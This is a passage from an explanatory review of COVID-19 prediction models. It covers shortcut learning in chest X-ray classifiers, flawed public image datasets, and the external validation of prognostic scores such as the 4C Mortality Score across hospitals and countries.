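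Another advantage of PRIEST was that its researchers had started before the pandemic. Goodacre, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and validation of a clinical severity score for acutely ill adults*, derived the score from a study that the British government's research institute had originally funded for use in an influenza pandemic. According to *Characterisation of 22445 patients attending UK emergency departments with suspected COVID-19 infection*, the researchers had already piloted the study and adapted it when COVID-19 arrived. Emergency staff recorded each patient's condition on a standard form at arrival, before anyone knew the outcome.

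## Why did image models score well for the wrong reasons?

Models that read chest X-rays had the same weaknesses as models built on blood tests and vital signs, such as small samples and poor validation. They also had a weakness of their own, in that they could separate the groups in a dataset by features unrelated to disease, called shortcuts. A neural network can do this because it receives the whole picture, including the edges, the lettering and the patient's posture. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) reports that researchers in 2020 and 2021 often claimed accuracies well over 90% for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays, and that biased datasets had probably inflated many of these results.

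Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from diagnostic models, and only some of the faults apply to models that predict deterioration or death.

### When the source gives away the answer

Suppose a team trains a neural network to detect COVID-19 with 400 X-rays of infected patients, collected from websites, and 400 X-rays of other people from one American hospital. The hospital's staff always put a small letter in the corner to mark the patient's left side, while the website images have a different letter or none. The network can reduce its training errors by using any feature that separates the two groups. Hazy lungs are an imperfect guide because some infected people have clear X-rays, but the letter separates the groups every time. The team then tests the network on a random fifth of the images, where the letter works just as well, and reports almost perfect accuracy. At a new hospital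 that puts the same letter on every X-ray, the network may do no better than guessing.

Hospitals had not yet published large sets of COVID-19 X-rays, so many teams took their positive images from one source and their negative images from an older archive. Every systematic difference between the two sources then matched the diagnosis exactly.

In the most extreme case, 16 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail took comparison images from a pre-pandemic pneumonia collection whose patients were all between one and five years old. The papers commonly failed to mention this. A toddler's chest is much smaller than an adult's and has different proportions, so a network can score very well by telling children from adults. If every COVID-19 patient in a dataset is an adult and every comparison patient is a small child, no known statistical correction can separate the effect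 of the disease from the effect of age.

Some researchers checked for shortcuts by hiding the lungs. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lung region from the images. A network could still tell which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test by Sadre and colleagues, in which models trained on X-rays without the lungs were about as accurate as models trained on the lungs alone.

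### Testing the classifiers at another hospital

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of the University of Washington rebuilt the kind of classifier that other teams had described and examined what it had learned. They had to rebuild it because researchers usually published directions for making their models instead of the trained models, as DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The findings therefore apply to the common design and not to any one published system.

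The team assembled two datasets. The first mixed unrelated sources, as was usual. The second was meant to be fairer because both of its sources came from the Valencia region of Spain.

| Dataset | Source of the COVID-19 X-rays | Source of the comparison X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| First | 408 images from 262 patients, collected from scientific papers and websites | 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at one American hospital |
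| Second | 1,596 images from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 images from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on each of two datasets and tested them on held-out patients from the same dataset and on patients from the other. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the classifiers lost between about half and three-fifths of their ability to separate positive from negative images. Performance fell even with the fairer Spanish dataset, whose positive and negative images still came from different hospitals and periods.

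The team tested two innocent explanations for this fall. First, the network might have been too flexible, so they tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on a fixed set of image features, but the gap was no smaller. Second, the two datasets might have defined COVID-19 differently, since X-rays printed in papers tend to show visible disease, while a patient with a positive swab may have clear lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained.

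To find out what the classifiers were using, the team made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on published images, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also changed the letters and the brightness of the borders. The altered images reliably fooled the classifiers. This shows that the classifiers relied on features that the generative networks had changed, but not which of those features they used.

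Editing X-rays by hand showed that one classifier relied partly on a letter marked on the image. In one example, researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to 50%. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the probability by more. The probability for the positive X-ray fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the classifier was not relying on the letter alone.

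In another example, moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appear in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundred times. These edits were made to individual images, so they do not show how often a letter or the position of the shoulders determines the result. But together with the fall in accuracy, they are strong evidence that the classifiers had learned the wrong features.

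### Shortcuts that work at more than one hospital

A classifier that does well at a second hospital has not necessarily learned the disease, because some shortcuts exist at both hospitals. One is the direction of the X-ray beam. Normally the patient stands facing the detector and the beam passes from back to front. For people too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and take the picture from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

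In the Spanish dataset, 58% of the images in the COVID-19 collection were front-to-back views, compared with 5% of the comparison images, even though the team had already removed X-rays of patients lying down. A rule that ignored the lungs and labelled every front-to-back view as COVID-19 would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on these data. In the first dataset, front-to-back views were less common in the COVID-19 collection (26%) than among the American images (40%), so the same rule would score about 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

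DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise the X-ray view and the patient's sex at hospitals they were not trained on. If COVID-19 is linked to the same feature at two hospitals, for example because more men than women have it at both, a classifier can use that feature to score well at both. Their own classifiers lost about half their performance at the new hospital, and some of the rest could also have come from shortcuts, so the team concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

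### Merged and renamed collections

Public image collections made the problem worse, partly because they were not designed for training prediction models. Radiologists' associations and websites had published case reports to teach radiologists, and volunteers gathered these into downloadable sets. Unusual or severe cases were more likely to be included than ordinary ones. Contributors could upload images freely, so users often could not confirm that a patient had COVID-19.

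Other people then combined the collections and redistributed them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". One person merged several collections without noticing that one of them already contained another. A developer who downloads two such datasets may believe they are independent when they share many images.

Using the same images in training and test data inflates measured accuracy because a large network can memorise individual pictures. Suppose a test set has 200 images, 80 of which were also in the training data. The network gets all 80 right from memory and 70% of the other 120, which is 84. The team reports an accuracy of 164 out of 200, or 82%, although the network's accuracy on new patients is 70%.

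Some published models were validated on data that overlapped with their training data. Roberts and colleagues found that Kana and colleagues claimed to have validated their model on an external dataset that already included both of their training datasets. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), who reviewed the datasets instead of the models in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, reported that Gomes and colleagues trained on the most popular public collection and validated on images from Hannover that were part of that collection.

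They searched for datasets up to the end of March 2021 and found 112 containing COVID-19 X-rays through a dataset search engine and 64 through research papers, with some overlap. They then excluded collections of case reports, copies and mixtures of other datasets, and any dataset without enough information about where its patients came from, which left nine.

Those nine had enough documentation for someone to assess their risk of bias, but that risk was not necessarily low. Seven gave the patients' sex and six gave their age, but only two recorded other illnesses and only three mentioned any possible limitations. The smallest had 71 patients.

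Developers rarely used even these. The review also covered 201 peer-reviewed papers that used COVID-19 X-ray datasets, many of which drew on several kinds of data.

| Kind of dataset | Share of the 201 papers that used it |
|---|---|
| Collections of published cases | 70% |
| Pre-pandemic datasets, usually for comparison patients | 60% |
| Mixtures of other datasets | about a third |
| Private hospital data | 17% |

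Only one of the nine assessable datasets, the most poorly documented, appeared in more than two papers. This is partly because no paper mentioned any of the nine before November 2020. A collection of published cases that Joseph Cohen and colleagues started early in the pandemic appeared in 68% of the papers.

Heavy use of one image collection creates a further problem, even if every team properly separates its training and test images. When hundreds of teams try to beat each other's scores on the same few hundred images, some will succeed by chance, and others will copy their designs. Roberts and colleagues call this community-wide overfitting.

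Image quality was another misleading clue. Many public images had been compressed for papers and websites, while hospital archives kept the originals. If only the COVID-19 images are compressed, a network can learn to treat the blur as a sign of COVID-19. Antony and colleagues sent X-rays through WhatsApp, as doctors in India did to use an AI service during the pandemic, and found that compression alone changed some of the diagnoses and often shifted the networks' focus towards features outside the lungs.

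*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for such differences before anyone builds a model on it. The researchers made networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. They found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled from others, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

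One of those three was the Valencia collection. DeGrave and colleagues took their COVID-19 images from it and paired them with negatives from an older archive, although the collection includes its own patients without COVID-19. Careful curation of a collection therefore does not prevent shortcuts once someone combines it with another. The check for sharpness and contrast would also miss a shortcut such as the patient's position.

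Image models for other diseases have also scored well for the wrong reasons. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* (Vega, Schneider and Satagopam, 2023) examined a model trained on pictures found through Google searches. Its developers reported 97% accuracy at distinguishing monkeypox from chickenpox, using only 90 pictures of the two diseases. Vega and colleagues covered the skin lesions with rectangles, retrained the model, and still got 94% accuracy.

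### What Roberts and colleagues found in 61 papers

These faults were common in the models that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, which used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The final group had 61 papers in the preprint and 62 in the journal version. The figures here are from the preprint.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
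| Relevant, judging by title and abstract | 415 |
| Kept after reading the full text | 319 |
| Documented well enough to review in detail | 61 |
| Judged to be of potential clinical use | 0 |

Poor documentation was the most common reason for excluding papers after the first screening. Of the 215 deep-learning papers excluded at this stage, 61% did not adequately explain how the developers chose the final model, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images. Roberts and colleagues stress that exclusion was not a judgement of a model's quality, and that some excluded papers had appeared in leading journals.

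The 61 remaining papers were therefore the best documented, but they still did badly on PROBAST, the checklist described in the previous section. The reviewers rated 54 of them at high risk of bias in at least one domain and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one.

The choice of patients was a major weakness in the imaging papers. Of the 61 papers, 45 were at high risk of bias for this reason, 10 were unclear and only 6 were at low risk. In the living review, only 18% of entries were at high risk because of how they chose patients, and the usual problem was the analysis. The difference makes sense, because most teams working with blood tests took all their patients from hospital records, while 32 of the imaging papers used public datasets.

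Testing was also weak. In 47 papers the developers did only internal validation, and 13 reported external validation, including the one by Kana and colleagues that reused its training data. Only 13 papers published their code, and seven of those included the trained model. Among the 37 papers that used deep learning alone, 26 did not report the age, sex or other characteristics of the patients in the training and test groups, so readers could not check whether the groups were comparable.

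The reviewers were strict in some respects. They could not tell what a deep network's features represented, so they rated the predictors as unclear in all 38 papers that used such features, however careful the developers had been. As a result, no deep-learning paper could be rated at low risk of bias in every domain. The reviewers also counted fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as too few, though they admitted that nobody knows in advance how many images a deep network needs.

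But the finding that no model was ready for clinical use does not depend on those choices. No paper met all three requirements: a description that others could reproduce, a method that followed good practice, and enough external validation to justify wider use.

### Which faults carry over to predicting outcomes?

Only 18 of the 61 papers concerned prognosis, and DeGrave and colleagues tested only diagnostic classifiers. A prognostic model compares COVID-19 patients with each other, so developers have no reason to include images of healthy toddlers or pre-pandemic images. The extreme case, in which each source supplies only one kind of patient, should therefore be rare among prognostic models.

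A milder version can still occur when researchers pool data from several hospitals. Suppose one hospital takes the sickest patients from its region and 250 of its 500 patients die, while 50 of 500 die at another. A network that has learned only to recognise the hospital from the style of the X-ray can give everyone at the first hospital a high risk and everyone at the second a low one. Its C index is 0.74 in the pooled data but 0.5 within each hospital, where doctors would use it. A random split would hide the problem because both hospitals would appear in the test set. Training on all hospitals but one and testing on the one left out, repeated for each hospital, would expose it, as Soda and colleagues did in Italy.

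The direction of the X-ray beam is probably a greater problem for prognosis than for diagnosis. Staff use the portable machine for patients who cannot stand, so the view reflects how ill they think the patient is. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues warn that a model may learn to associate the standing view with a better outcome. That prediction would often be right, but it would repeat a judgement doctors had already made. The model would also fail at a hospital that used portable machines for all its COVID-19 patients.

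Medical equipment visible in an X-ray has a similar effect. A breathing tube or heart monitor wires show what treatment the patient is getting, much as the oxygen device did in the records used by CO-RISK. In ChestX-ray14, the pre-pandemic collection on which the NYU team pretrained their network, about 80% of the patients labelled as having a collapsed lung already had a chest drain to treat it. This matters less for pretraining, where a network mainly needs to learn useful filters, than for a final model. The NYU team excluded X-rays taken after a patient had deteriorated, which should have removed most breathing tubes but not necessarily other equipment.

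When the same X-ray is in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by memorising it. Several X-rays of one patient can cause the same problem, and people in hospital with COVID-19 often had several. If a developer divides the images at random instead of dividing the patients, the network may recognise a ribcage or a pacemaker from training and use that patient's known outcome to predict death or survival. Roberts and colleagues ask researchers to state how they kept all of each patient's images in the same set.

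Models trained on case collections work poorly on other patients for a different reason. The collections rarely record how patients' illnesses ended. Of the nine assessable datasets, four recorded outcomes such as death or intensive care, and only two of those also recorded treatment. Without treatment data, a model cannot tell a patient who recovered easily from one who recovered because of a new drug.

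Training networks to grade the visible damage, as in the severity scores described earlier, can avoid some of these problems. DeGrave and colleagues recommend this because the label then depends on the lungs and not on where the image came from. A doctor can also check the grade against the image.

Sex and age are harder to classify as shortcuts. A network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, which also shows some signs of age. Both predict death from COVID-19, so a network that uses them will rank patients fairly well, including at other hospitals. But doctors already have both on the patient's chart, which may partly explain why X-rays that scored 0.738 alone in New York added so little to a clinical model that included age. External validation cannot detect this redundancy. Researchers have to compare the image model, on the same patients, with one that uses age, sex and vital signs.

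## How did the models perform on patients from other hospitals?

Before using a published model, a hospital needed to know how well the model worked on its own patients and whether the model ranked them better than a measurement the staff already had. Gupta and colleagues tested 22 models for both at University College Hospital London in 2020. Later studies repeated parts of the test in other hospitals and countries.

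### Twenty-two models at one London hospital

Gupta and colleagues started with 37 studies of prognostic models and could test 22 models from 19 of them. Five were older scores, including NEWS2 and CURB-65. The other 17 were built for COVID-19, ten of them with data from China. The team rebuilt each model from its published description and asked the developers for missing details. Where a web calculator existed, they checked their version against it.

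They applied the models to 411 consecutive adults who entered the hospital between 1 February and 30 April 2020, using measurements from the first 24 hours. The patients' median age was 66; 180 (43.8%) deteriorated and 115 (28.0%) died. The team excluded patients who had transferred from another hospital or caught the virus during their stay, because the models predict from a patient's condition on arrival.

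The benchmark was five single measurements chosen in advance: age, frailty, oxygen saturation on room air, C-reactive protein and lymphocyte count. Of these, oxygen saturation best predicted deterioration and age best predicted death. The table compares the five measurements with some of the models, most of which are named after their lead developer.

| Model or measurement | Outcome | AUROC | Calibration slope |
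|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | Deterioration within 24 hours | 0.78 | – |
| Carr | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| **Oxygen saturation alone** | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 | – |
| Zhang | Deterioration in hospital | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Huang | Deterioration in hospital | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Ji | Deterioration within 10 days | 0.56 | – |
| **Age alone** | Death in hospital | 0.76 | – |
| Xie | Death in hospital | 0.76 | 0.83 |
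| CURB-65 | Death within 30 days | 0.75 | – |
| Hu | Death in hospital | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Yan | Death in hospital | 0.58 | – |

No model predicted death better than age alone. For deterioration, only Carr's model and NEWS2 had a higher AUROC than oxygen saturation, and only by 0.02. With 411 patients, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so these differences could easily be due to chance. NEWS2 also had an easier task because it predicted over a shorter period, and predictions were generally less accurate further ahead.

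Two of the British points scores in the test, Galloway and TACTIC, included a chest X-ray severity score along with age and blood tests. Their AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.70. Blood oxygen measured with a finger clip did at least as well.

Oxygen saturation predicts deterioration well partly because doctors use it to decide who needs help with breathing. Age does not have this advantage in predicting death, except that it influences which treatments doctors choose.

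### Risks that were too extreme

The calibration slope shows how much a model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 50% for one patient and 91% for another, so that the second patient's odds are ten times the first's. The actual ratio of their odds at the hospital would be ten raised to the power of the slope. For Carr's model, which had a slope of 1.04, the ratio would be about 11, close to the predicted ten. For Huang's, which had a slope of 0.18, it would be only 1.5, the same as between risks of 40% and 50%.

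Calibration-in-the-large shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall, which the slope does not. Carr's model had an almost perfect slope, but its calibration-in-the-large was 0.33, so a hospital would have had to multiply all its predicted odds by about 1.4 to get the average risk right. For Huang's model the figure was −4.26, so a hospital would have had to divide the predicted odds by about 70. That correction turns a predicted risk of 98% into 41%.

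The patients' measurements may explain why Huang's model did so badly. Two of its four predictors are a C-reactive protein above 10 mg/L and a lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) above 250 U/L. At least three-quarters of the London patients with a result were above each cut-off, so these tests raised the predicted risk for most patients and did little to separate them. The model was also built to predict "severe" disease, which could be defined by an oxygen saturation of 93% or less. The median saturation on arrival in London was 91%, so more than half the patients with a reading already met that definition. Gupta and colleagues tested the model against a stricter outcome, death or breathing support, which must account for some of the overestimate.

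All nine models that gave a probability had visibly poor calibration, and seven of the nine calibration slopes were below 0.84. Low slopes usually result from overfitting, which is likely given the small datasets described earlier.

### Net benefit

A doctor who uses a model has to act on some level of risk, and each choice of level produces some useful alarms and some false ones. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

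net benefit = sensitivity × event rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate) × w

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly does not flag. The weight w is the odds of the outcome at the risk threshold where the doctor would act. A doctor who moves patients to closer monitoring at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary moves for each necessary one. A false alarm therefore does a quarter as much harm as a correct alarm does good, and w is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. At a threshold of 40%, w is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds.

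Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60, both invented figures, among the 411 London patients, of whom 180 actually deteriorated. It would flag 144 of those 180 and, on average, 92.4 of the 231 who did not deteriorate. Monitoring everyone closely instead would catch all 180 but produce 231 false alarms.

| | Threshold 20% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | (144 − ¼ × 92.4) ÷ 411 = 0.294 | (144 − ⅔ × 92.4) ÷ 411 = 0.200 |
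| Monitor everyone | (180 − ¼ × 231) ÷ 411 = 0.297 | (180 − ⅔ × 231) ÷ 411 = 0.063 |
| Monitor no one | 0 | 0 |

At the 20% threshold, using the model is slightly worse than watching every patient, because nearly half will deteriorate and false alarms count as less harmful than missing 36 people. At the 40% threshold, false alarms count as more harmful, and the model is clearly better. Its advantage of 0.137 is equivalent to finding about 14 more deteriorating patients for every 100 assessed, with no extra false alarms.

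The example is simplified, since a real model flags fewer patients as the threshold rises, which changes its sensitivity and specificity. The example also assumes that the hospital can monitor everyone, which a hospital short of beds cannot do.

Gupta and colleagues calculated net benefit for every model at risk thresholds from 0 to 50%. At the higher thresholds, all the models did better than treating everyone. But across the range, none was consistently better than using oxygen saturation alone to predict deterioration or age alone to predict death. This comparison favored the models, because the team first recalibrated each one to the London patients. A hospital that used the published versions would have acted on worse risk estimates. Gupta and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend any of the models for routine use.

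### How far the London result goes

The study covers one hospital, so it cannot show how much a model's accuracy varies between places. Only 183 of the 411 patients had an LDH result and 153 had a result for D-dimer, a blood test for clotting. The team filled the gaps with several sets of estimated values, which may have weakened the models that rely on these tests, including Yan's and Xie's. Results were similar when they used only patients with complete data.

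They also could not test models that needed CT scans or blood from an artery, because the hospital did not routinely collect either, or models whose developers had not published the full equation. The search for models ended on 5 May 2020, too early to include the 4C Mortality Score.

Including patients who deteriorated soon after arrival may have made every method look better than it was. When the team excluded those who deteriorated within four hours, accuracy was lower overall. Doctors have little need for a prediction about patients who need breathing support almost as soon as they arrive.

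### Chinese models in American hospitals

Models lost similar amounts of accuracy in the United States. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* (El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) tested four models from China on 1,634 patients in the veterans' health system, 29% of whom died. The developers had reported AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92, but among the veterans they were between 0.63 and 0.72, and all four models were poorly calibrated. The veterans were unusual patients, since 95% were men and their average age was 69. Models that depend heavily on age will do less well where most patients are old.

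A study in Chicago had a more encouraging result. Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, expected that models from elsewhere might not predict well at the University of Illinois Hospital, where many patients were Black or Hispanic. They found 41 papers with relevant models but could use only eight, because most of the others lacked a published equation or needed measurements the hospital did not have. All eight came from China. The team tested them, without retraining, on patients admitted from 9 May 2020 and discharged by 18 August.

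| Predictors | Reported AUROC | AUROC in Chicago (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, LDH, C-reactive protein | 0.95 | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Ten, including age, LDH, chronic illnesses and chest X-ray | 0.88 | 0.84 (0.78–0.91) |
| Age, LDH, lymphocytes, oxygen saturation (Xie) | 0.98 | 0.84 (0.73–0.94) |
| Urea, D-dimer | 0.94 | 0.73 (0.62–0.83) |
| Urea, D-dimer, lymphocyte percentage | 0.99 | 0.72 (0.61–0.82) |
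| Age, sex, C-reactive protein, creatinine, three blood counts (Zhang) | 0.91 | 0.72 (0.58–0.86) |
| LDH, C-reactive protein, lymphocyte percentage (Yan) | 0.99 | 0.69 (0.60–0.79) |
| Age, C-reactive protein, D-dimer, lymphocytes (Hu) | 0.90 | 0.68 (0.51–0.81) |

The ten-predictor model estimates the risk of death or intensive care, and the others estimate the risk of death. Every model's AUROC fell, but the three models in the table that use both age and LDH stayed at 0.84 or above.

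Yan's rule, which uses LDH but not age, did poorly. Galanter and colleagues attribute this to its cut-off. The rule predicts death for anyone with an LDH above 365, whatever the other results. The upper quartile among the hospital's patients was 417, so more than a quarter of those with a result were above the cut-off, yet only 10% of the test patients died. In London, where the median was 395, the rule would have predicted death for more than half the patients with a result. A logistic regression is less vulnerable because a somewhat higher LDH raises the predicted risk by a limited amount, and the patient's age can outweigh it.

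The researchers also built their own model from the hospital's first 309 patients. Its AUROC was 0.98 on those patients and 0.84 on the later ones, where it predicted no better than the best model developed elsewhere.

The small test group limits the Chicago evidence. It had 207 patients, 21 of whom died, and the best model could produce a prediction for only 141 of the 207. The researchers did not fill in missing blood test results, reasoning that a doctor at the bedside could not do so either. Depending on the model, about 20% to 31% of patients had no prediction. Doctors ordered some of these tests at their own discretion, so the patients with results may have differed from those without. Doctors also ordered LDH tests less often over time, and the share of patients without one rose from 17% to 28%.

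The patients were younger than those in London and their ages varied widely, which makes ranking easier. Three of the models ranked patients well, but the study did not report calibration, so it is unclear whether their predicted risks were accurate.

An even simpler tool did moderately well in Michigan. Epic, the most widely used electronic record system in the United States, could calculate a COVID-19 risk score from a patient's age, sex, chronic illnesses and a few other facts. A doctor devised the score from official lists of risk factors, without fitting it to patient data. *External validation of a clinical risk score to predict hospital admission* (Halalau, Imam and colleagues, 2020) covered 2,025 patients at eight hospitals, 1,290 of whom were admitted. Of those admitted, 4% in the score's green band died, 16% in the yellow band and 35% in the red band.

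The paper reports a C index of 0.75 for death, but the researchers got this figure by refitting the weights to the same patients, so it does not measure the score as Epic calculated it. They report a C index of 0.52 for the coloured bands, which is close to guessing, but this cannot be right because the deaths and survivors they list for each band give 0.70.

### Pooling patients from 18 countries

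A model's result at one hospital can be unusually good or bad by chance, or because the hospital's patients are unusual. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, therefore tested eight models on 46,914 patients from 18 countries, including the 411 from London. The patients entered hospital between November 2019 and April 2021. The team divided them into 27 groups, each from one hospital, cohort or country. They measured each model's accuracy within each group and averaged the results, so that Mexico, which supplied 60% of the patients, did not dominate the average.

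Each average has two ranges. The confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known. The prediction interval shows where the result would probably fall in a new hospital or country, which is what a hospital choosing a model needs to know. The table gives the four best models with their prediction intervals in brackets.

| Model | Groups tested | C index | Deaths for every 100 predicted | Calibration slope |
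|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | 71 (21–239) | 1.22 |
| Wang (clinical) | 24 | 0.77 (0.63–0.87) | 65 (23–189) | 0.50 |
| Xie | 9 | 0.75 (0.58–0.86) | 96 (21–428) | 0.45 |
| Hu | 16 | 0.74 (0.41–0.92) | 61 (15–248) | 0.32 |

The other four models averaged below 0.70. The Wang, Xie and Hu models did worse than in their original studies, which had reported C indexes between 0.83 and 0.98. The 4C score did as well as in its original study, where it scored 0.79 and then 0.77.

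Wang's model, built from data on 296 patients, 19 of whom died, has only three predictors: age and a history of high blood pressure or heart disease. It still ranked patients better on average than the Xie and Hu models, which need blood tests, although the models could not all be tested on the same groups of patients. This fits the London finding that age alone provides much of the available information about who will die.

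The models' predicted risks were much less reliable than their rankings of patients by risk. On average, 96 patients died for every 100 deaths Xie's model predicted, but in a new place the number could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 428. Its calibration slope of 0.45 means it predicted too few deaths among low-risk patients and too many among high-risk ones, and these errors partly cancel out in the total.

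Much of the variation in the models' performance between hospitals comes from differences in who was admitted and how they were treated. In one Brazilian hospital, 4% of patients died, compared with 47% in the data from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. A model with a fixed baseline risk can predict risk accurately for both only if its predictors explain the whole difference. When researchers estimated the models' performance in each country, no model predicted risk accurately in all of them.

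De Jong and colleagues conclude that hospitals should recalibrate even the best models before using them. In the simplest form of recalibration, a hospital uses its own records to estimate two numbers, one that shifts every patient's predicted log-odds up or down and one that stretches or shrinks the differences between patients. This doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot correct a poor ranking.

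### Independent tests of the 4C Mortality Score

The pooled estimate for the 4C score comes from only six groups, because few datasets contained all eight of its predictors. Lombardi, Azoyan and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of prognostic scores for COVID-19*, compared it with 31 other scores in a larger sample, 14,343 patients at public hospitals in and around Paris, of whom 18% died within 30 days. Of the 27 scores that had an earlier published AUROC, 19 had a significantly lower one in Paris and only one, the 4C score, had a significantly higher one.

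The 4C score had the highest AUROC for death, at 0.793, followed by ABCS at 0.790. The most important predictor in ABCS was troponin, a marker of heart damage. Only seven of the 32 scores exceeded 0.75. The scores did worse when the outcome included transfer to intensive care, probably because transfers also depend on free beds and doctors' judgement. The best AUROC for that outcome was 0.724.

In Paris, age contributed most to the predictions of five of the seven leading scores, including 4C. Six of the seven, including 4C, overestimated the risk of death. Lombardi and colleagues were able to correct this by refitting the weights to their own patients.

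*External validation of the 4C Mortality Score for hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (Gordon, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2022) tested the score on records of 6,802 patients who came through 99 American emergency departments between March and September 2020. The AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.763 in the British validation data when the scores were grouped in the same way. But the British death rates were too high for the American patients by an average of 6 percentage points. One likely reason is that the American study excluded patients who had declined full resuscitation if their heart stopped. These patients are often old or very ill, so leaving them out lowers the death rate.

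C-reactive protein was missing for 39% of the American patients. When the researchers dropped it from the score, the AUROC barely changed, at 0.776, and the average error in predicted risk fell to 0.7 points. They recommend using the score without it. Calibration probably improved mainly because dropping the test lowers the average patient's score from 9.0 to 7.7, and the researchers then looked up the British death rate for that lower score. This roughly recalibrates the score for a population in which fewer people die, but would make the predictions worse where the original score was already accurate.

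Two smaller studies reported death rates for the four risk groups that Knight and colleagues had proposed. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* covered 959 patients in southern Ontario, Canada, and *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* covered 527 patients at one Swiss hospital.

| Points | Britain (original) | Ontario | Switzerland |
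|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 4–8 | 9.9% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 9–14 | 31.4% | 27.2% | 17.7% |
| 15 or more | 61.5% | 54.2% | 66.7% |

The death rate rose with the score in all three countries, so the score still ranked patients by risk. The predicted risks were close to the actual death rates in Ontario, where 23% of patients died overall. They were too high in Switzerland, where 10% died, except in the top group, which had only nine patients. Nobody in the lowest group died in either study. That is reassuring for decisions about whom to send home, but the Swiss group had only 65 people, and a group that size could have no deaths even if the true death rate were 4%. These patients had also all been admitted, like those in the original study.

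In Ontario, the AUROC was 0.77 overall and 0.81 in the first wave. In Japan, *Clinical Utility of 4C Mortality Scores among Japanese COVID-19 Patients* also found that the 4C score predicted death better than older scores such as CURB-65. *Fully independent validation of eleven prognostic scores* (2024) describes the boundaries of the four risk groups as apparently arbitrary and replaces the groups with three based on the risks in its own population.

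These tests make the 4C score the best supported of the early models for predicting death, but it is unclear from them how much the score adds to age. Age alone had an AUROC of 0.76 in the London patients, while the 4C score had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 in other patients, so the small gap could be due to differences between the patients as easily as to the score's other seven predictors.

### Hospitals without the necessary tests

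Most of this evidence comes from hospitals that could measure urea, C-reactive protein or LDH on the day a patient arrived. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) looked for models that would work where such tests were scarce. They used World Health Organization data on 11,338 patients admitted up to September 2021 in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Guinea, India, Niger, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

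The researchers started with 144 models from the living review that predicted death or intensive care admission in hospital patients. They excluded 35 because of a high risk of bias in the choice of patients or predictors. Another 94 needed predictors, such as blood tests or scans, that the data lacked or that were missing for more than 80% of patients. Of the remaining 15, they could test only four because they could not obtain the full equations for the other 11, even after emailing the developers.

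| Model | Outcome | Predictors | AUROC (prediction interval) | Events for every 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, without blood tests | Death | Age, sex, chronic illnesses, symptoms | 0.84 (0.59–0.95) | 436 |
| Berzuini | Death | Age, oxygen saturation, breathing rate, smoking | 0.81 (0.62–0.92) | 74 |
| Wang (clinical) | Death | Age, high blood pressure, heart disease | 0.76 (0.62–0.87) | 132 |
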